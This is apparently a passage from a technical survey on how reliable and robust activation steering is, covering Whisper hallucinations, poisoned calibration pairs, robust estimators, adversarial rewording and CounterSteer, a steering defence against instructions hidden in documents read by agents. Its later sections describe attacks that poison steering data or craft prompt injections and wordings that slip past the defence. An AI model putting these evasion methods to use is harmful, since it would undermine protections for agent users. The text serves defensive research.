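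Whisper often produces fluent sentences when a recording contains only noise. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with steering in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. They counted a noise recording as a failure if Whisper's own filter let it through as speech. Their ordinary steering vector was the average difference in activations between recordings that the filter stopped and recordings that it let through. Adding this vector at the last encoder layer of the large model lowered the failure rate only from 86.9% to 82.4%, and raised the word error rate on clear English speech from 2.1% to 4.1%.

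Changing ten features of a sparse autoencoder at the same layer worked much better. Failures fell to 29.0%, and the error rate on clear English rose only to 2.4%. On one collection of Chinese speech, however, the character error rate rose from 9.3% to 42.9%. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese. Even without steering, passing the activations through it roughly doubled the errors there on average.

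The choice of layer again had a large effect. In the small model, changing autoencoder features at the first layer eliminated almost all failures on noise but raised the word error rate on clear English above 100%. Aparin and colleagues had tuned the strength of the change for the last layer, so a weaker change at the first layer might have raised the error rate less.

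## Poisoned calibration data and attacks on the steered model

In most of the cases so far, researchers estimated the steering vector from examples they made or collected themselves. An attacker could make the correction fail by tampering with those examples or by writing inputs on which the vector works badly. Almost all the evidence on these attacks comes from steering the behaviour of language models, for example towards seeking power, rather than from removing corruptions. But a behaviour vector and a corruption direction are both averages of activation differences, so whatever follows from the averaging applies to both.

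### Agreement among the pairs

Steering can go wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. They computed each vector from 250 pairs and measured how far it shifted the model towards the answer that shows the behaviour. On average, steering moved the model in the intended direction, but it pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across question sets.

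Steering had larger effects and pushed in the wrong direction less often on sets where the individual differences dᵢ agreed more closely in direction. Braun and colleagues measured this agreement as the cosine between each dᵢ and the vector v. Clear separation of the two groups along v also predicted success, much as separability did in robot models.

This agreement is closely related to the limit on steering from the first section. If all the dᵢ have the same length and their average cosine with v is c, then v accounts for a fraction c² of the squared displacement. If the average cosine is 0.5, subtracting v removes only a quarter of the squared displacement. An engineer can check the average cosine before steering the model.

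The check requires meaningful pairs because agreement depends on how the examples are paired, although the vector is the same however they are paired. A clean photograph and its corrupted copy form an obvious pair, but methods such as NEO average a stream of images and so have no pairs to compare.

Braun and colleagues also found that steering vectors for the same behaviour varied widely from one sample to the next when each sample had 5 to 30 examples, but were almost identical with 200 to 500. They tested only one model and are unsure whether their results extend to methods that use projection.

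### Three kinds of bad examples

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) replaced part of an 800-pair calibration set with bad pairs, for six behaviours in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The bad pairs were random characters, good examples with their labels swapped, or examples of a different behaviour.

Let v be the vector from clean pairs and ε the share of bad pairs. If the bad pairs are random texts, their differences average to roughly zero, so the vector should shrink to (1 − ε)v. Swapped pairs contribute the opposite of what they should, which gives (1 − 2ε)v. Pairs for another behaviour, with its own vector w, give (1 − ε)v + εw, which also points in a different direction. The table assumes that w is as long as v and that the cosine between them is −0.67, the value for two of the behaviours tested.

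| Share of bad pairs | Random text: length left | Swapped labels: length left | Other behaviour: length left along v | Other behaviour: change of angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 83% | 5° |
| 20% | 80% | 60% | 67% | 13° |
| 30% | 70% | 40% | 50% | 24° |
| 40% | 60% | 20% | 33% | 42° |

The measured vectors followed this pattern. Random text shortened them but barely changed their direction. Swapped labels shortened them much more, and only examples of another behaviour changed their direction substantially.

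Steering tolerated swapped labels, random text and examples of another behaviour in up to about 10% to 20% of the pairs. Beyond that, swapped labels clearly weakened it, while random text often made little difference even at 40%. Examples of another behaviour did the most damage, because they weakened the intended effect and often introduced the other behaviour. When the two behaviours were similar, the intended effect changed less and sometimes improved, but the other behaviour still grew stronger.

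Such tampering would be hard to notice, because scores on a general test of 100 questions barely changed and the intended behaviour still appeared. Using about ten times as many pairs, with the same share of bad ones, did not solve the problem.

The tolerance of 10% to 20% applies to these kinds of bad pairs. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that small, deliberate edits spread across the calibration texts could redirect a vector while preserving its advertised effect. Removing the known harmful component undid about 82% of the damage.

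### Consequences for corruption directions

Errors in length are easier to repair. If v is too short, an engineer who tunes the steering strength α on trustworthy examples will choose a larger α. Projection removal does not depend on the length of v, so random or swapped pairs should hardly affect it unless they shrink v almost to zero.

Subspace removal has a different weakness, because SVD ranks directions by squared length. If 5% of the pairs have differences five times as long as the rest, they account for more of the total squared length than the other 95%. An attacker could use such pairs to place a chosen direction in the corruption subspace, and removing it might then delete information about the classes. Swapping the clean and corrupted members of a pair has no effect if the average isn't subtracted first, because it only turns dᵢ into −dᵢ and SVD finds the same directions either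 way. Anderson and colleagues tested only vectors, so the attack on subspace removal remains a prediction.

Calibration data is unlikely to be poisoned when an engineer makes it by blurring a trusted set of photographs with a program. The risk is greater for methods that keep calibrating while in use. NEO and activation shifting average over whatever images arrive, so anyone who can submit images can influence the correction. Unlike planting a backdoor, this requires no access to the network's training.

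### Averages that resist bad examples

Robust estimators try to find the mean of the good examples without knowing which ones are bad. The one that worked best for Anderson and colleagues comes from Lee and Valiant. In outline, it has three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary mean and use it to mark out a central region that contains most of the examples.
2. Give each example outside this region less weight the further away it lies.
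3. Return the weighted average.

Anderson and colleagues applied the estimator separately to the examples with and without the behaviour, then subtracted one result from the other. With up to 30% random text, steering worked as well as if they had left out the bad pairs. With swapped labels, steering came close to that standard, mainly because the estimator restored the vector's length. The estimator changed almost nothing on untampered data.

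The estimator was less reliable when the bad examples showed a behaviour similar to the target. When a wealth-seeking set contained power-seeking examples, the estimator misclassified good examples as outliers, and the repaired vector was closer to power-seeking than the unrepaired one. A corruption direction could have the same problem if, for instance, someone mixed examples of one kind of blur into the calibration set for another.

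Most other robust estimators returned nearly the same vector as the ordinary mean. Their guarantees typically assume that the good examples form a roughly Gaussian cloud and far outnumber the dimensions, but this dataset had 800 pairs and thousands of dimensions. Some methods for removing outliers detected none. Median-of-means is also vulnerable because it averages the examples in groups before taking the median of those averages. If a fifth of all examples are bad, nearly every group probably contains some, so they influence the median too.

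Anderson and colleagues also tried computing each pair's difference first, then taking a robust mean of the differences. This usually removed less of the damage. It might work better for exact image pairs, where the subtraction cancels the photograph's content and could make a bad pair stand out.

### Perturbed text at run time

An attacker without access to the calibration set can still change the input. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested such attacks on five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They steered the models towards six behaviours and used automatic searches to alter words or characters in the test questions while keeping the meaning similar. Each search stopped once the steered model assigned the intended answer a probability below 30%.

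Their main measure, directional robustness, is the share of questions on which steering still pushes the model towards the intended answer. The largest drop was from 74% to 10%, for a vector computed by principal component analysis in Qwen3-14B. The table gives the results on three of the behaviours for vectors computed, like v, as an average difference.

| Model | Following a religion | Conscientiousness | Self-improvement |
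|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% → 54% | 97% → 52% | 88% → 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53% → 48% | 90% → 41% | 81% → 33% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63% → 46% | 49% → 50% | 62% → 50% |

At 50%, steering pushes the model the wrong way as often as the right way. Most of the vectors ended up near or below that level, although some had started there. Ordinary typing errors should do less harm, because the searches were designed to find wordings on which the steered model failed.

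Le and Le also conclude that steering became weaker on nearly every question. For the average-difference vectors, this is largely true of the two smaller models in the table, where the effect shrank on 73% to 97% of questions. In the largest model it shrank on 50% to 66%, not far from the 50% expected if the changes were random.

### A layer chosen in advance

Engineers usually choose the steering layer before they know which corruptions the inputs will contain. Le and Le perturbed the calibration texts and reran LayerNavigator, which automatically scores each layer by how well the two groups of activations separate and how consistent the differences between pairs are. The paper's summary gives a maximum shift of 17 layers in the chosen layer, but its detailed results include shifts of 20. The average-difference vectors were more stable, with average shifts of about one to seven layers.

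They also tried every layer to find where steering worked best. For average-difference vectors in Qwen3-14B, LayerNavigator's choice was one or two layers from the best layer on clean text but 9 to 17 layers away on perturbed text.

A defence calibrated on one kind of typing error could therefore have both the wrong vector and the wrong layer for another kind, and a test on the original examples wouldn't reveal either problem. But the number of layers the best layer moves by isn't enough to judge how serious this is. If many layers work almost equally well, a small change can move the best layer a long way, and steering at the original layer would still work almost as well. Le and Le do not tabulate how much of the steering effect is lost.

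They then estimated the vectors from perturbed texts without changing the model's weights, which they call adversarial training. This restored part of the lost effect for average-difference and principal-component vectors in the medium and large models, mostly without weakening steering on clean text. Vectors from trained classifiers improved less, and ODESteer, which adapts its correction to each activation, hardly improved. Le and Le show these results as curves for each layer and give no overall figure for the recovery. LayerNavigator also often failed to pick the layer where the new vectors worked best, so an engineer would have to search for it.

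Corruption directions come from corrupted examples, so they already have this partial protection, at least against the corruptions in the calibration set.

### CounterSteer: instructions hidden in documents

Language-model agents read emails, web pages and other documents while carrying out a user's task. An attacker can hide instructions in these documents for the agent to obey. The hidden text is a deliberate corruption of the input, because it should not change what the agent does. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses steering to suppress the text's effect on the agent.

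The direction d comes from pairs of similar episodes, one in which the model followed a hidden instruction and one in which it resisted. Russinovich kept a direction only if subtracting it made the model less obedient to such instructions at a strength that left its ordinary abilities intact. In four of the five models, adding it also made the model more obedient; in the fifth, the attacks already succeeded every time. One rejected direction separated attacks cleanly but left their success rate at about 30%, so here too, recognising a corruption did not help to repair it.

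While the model reads a document, CounterSteer changes the activation of every token in it at three layers:

h′ = |h| · (h − ασd) / |h − ασd|

Here d has length one, and σ is the standard deviation of the calibration activations along d. The division and multiplication restore the activation's original length. There is no gate, so an attacker has no detector to fool, but harmless documents receive the same correction.

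The table shows the results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The last column compares performance on harmless tasks with that of the unsteered model.

| Model | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, steering | Harmless-task performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
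| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Steering can hurt performance more when the model has to reason about the document. When Russinovich put multiple-choice questions inside steered text, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 70.2%. Two random directions of equal strength reduced performance on harmless tasks even more than the fitted one, so the loss probably comes largely from disturbing the activations at all. Protection depended more on the direction used. In a separate test, attacks succeeded in 2.6% of cases with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a random one.

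### When the attacker knows the vector

Russinovich assumed that attackers would know the method and could obtain the vector, and tested gpt-oss-20b against several of them:

| Attack | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated automatic rewriting against the running agent | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Optimisation against a rebuilt copy of the vector | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Optimisation against the exact vector | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
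| Search over 24 wordings to alter a detail of a legitimate action | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

The rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.975 with the real one, so keeping the vector secret would achieve little. However, knowing the vector did not give the attacker an easy way past the defence. The particular attack tested succeeded in two of 52 attempts, so its true success rate is probably between 1% and 13%.

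That result does not rule out a better attack. On the unsteered model, the optimised texts succeeded in 22 cases and the plain hidden instructions in 26, so the optimisation had not produced generally stronger attacks. Russinovich also tried the optimisation on attacks that alter a detail of a legitimate action, such as an address, and found no success attributable to it. But the first version of the optimisation aimed at a sequence of steps that none of 306 real successful attacks had followed, and a corrected version mostly failed to converge. On Qwen3-30B, none of 16 examples succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 21%. Russinovich calls the Qwen3-30B test inconclusive and does not count the other tests as proof of robustness.

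The search over wordings succeeded on 13 of 18 examples without any knowledge of the vector. Some of the most effective wordings were mild, whereas the direction came largely from instructions that claimed authority. A direction may not transfer to wordings unlike those it came from, and an attacker can search for such wordings deliberately.

Russinovich tested one way of exploiting the formula. Because the correction has a fixed size, it changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. Lengthening the activations by 25% would have been enough to seriously weaken the defence, but none of the texts tested lengthened the hidden instruction's activations by even 1%.

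A more direct attack, optimising text to have as small a component along d as possible, remains untested. It would threaten any defence based on a fixed corruption direction. In the two-dimensional example, the second corruption escaped both subtraction and projection removal by accident, but an attacker who knows the vector could search for such a change.
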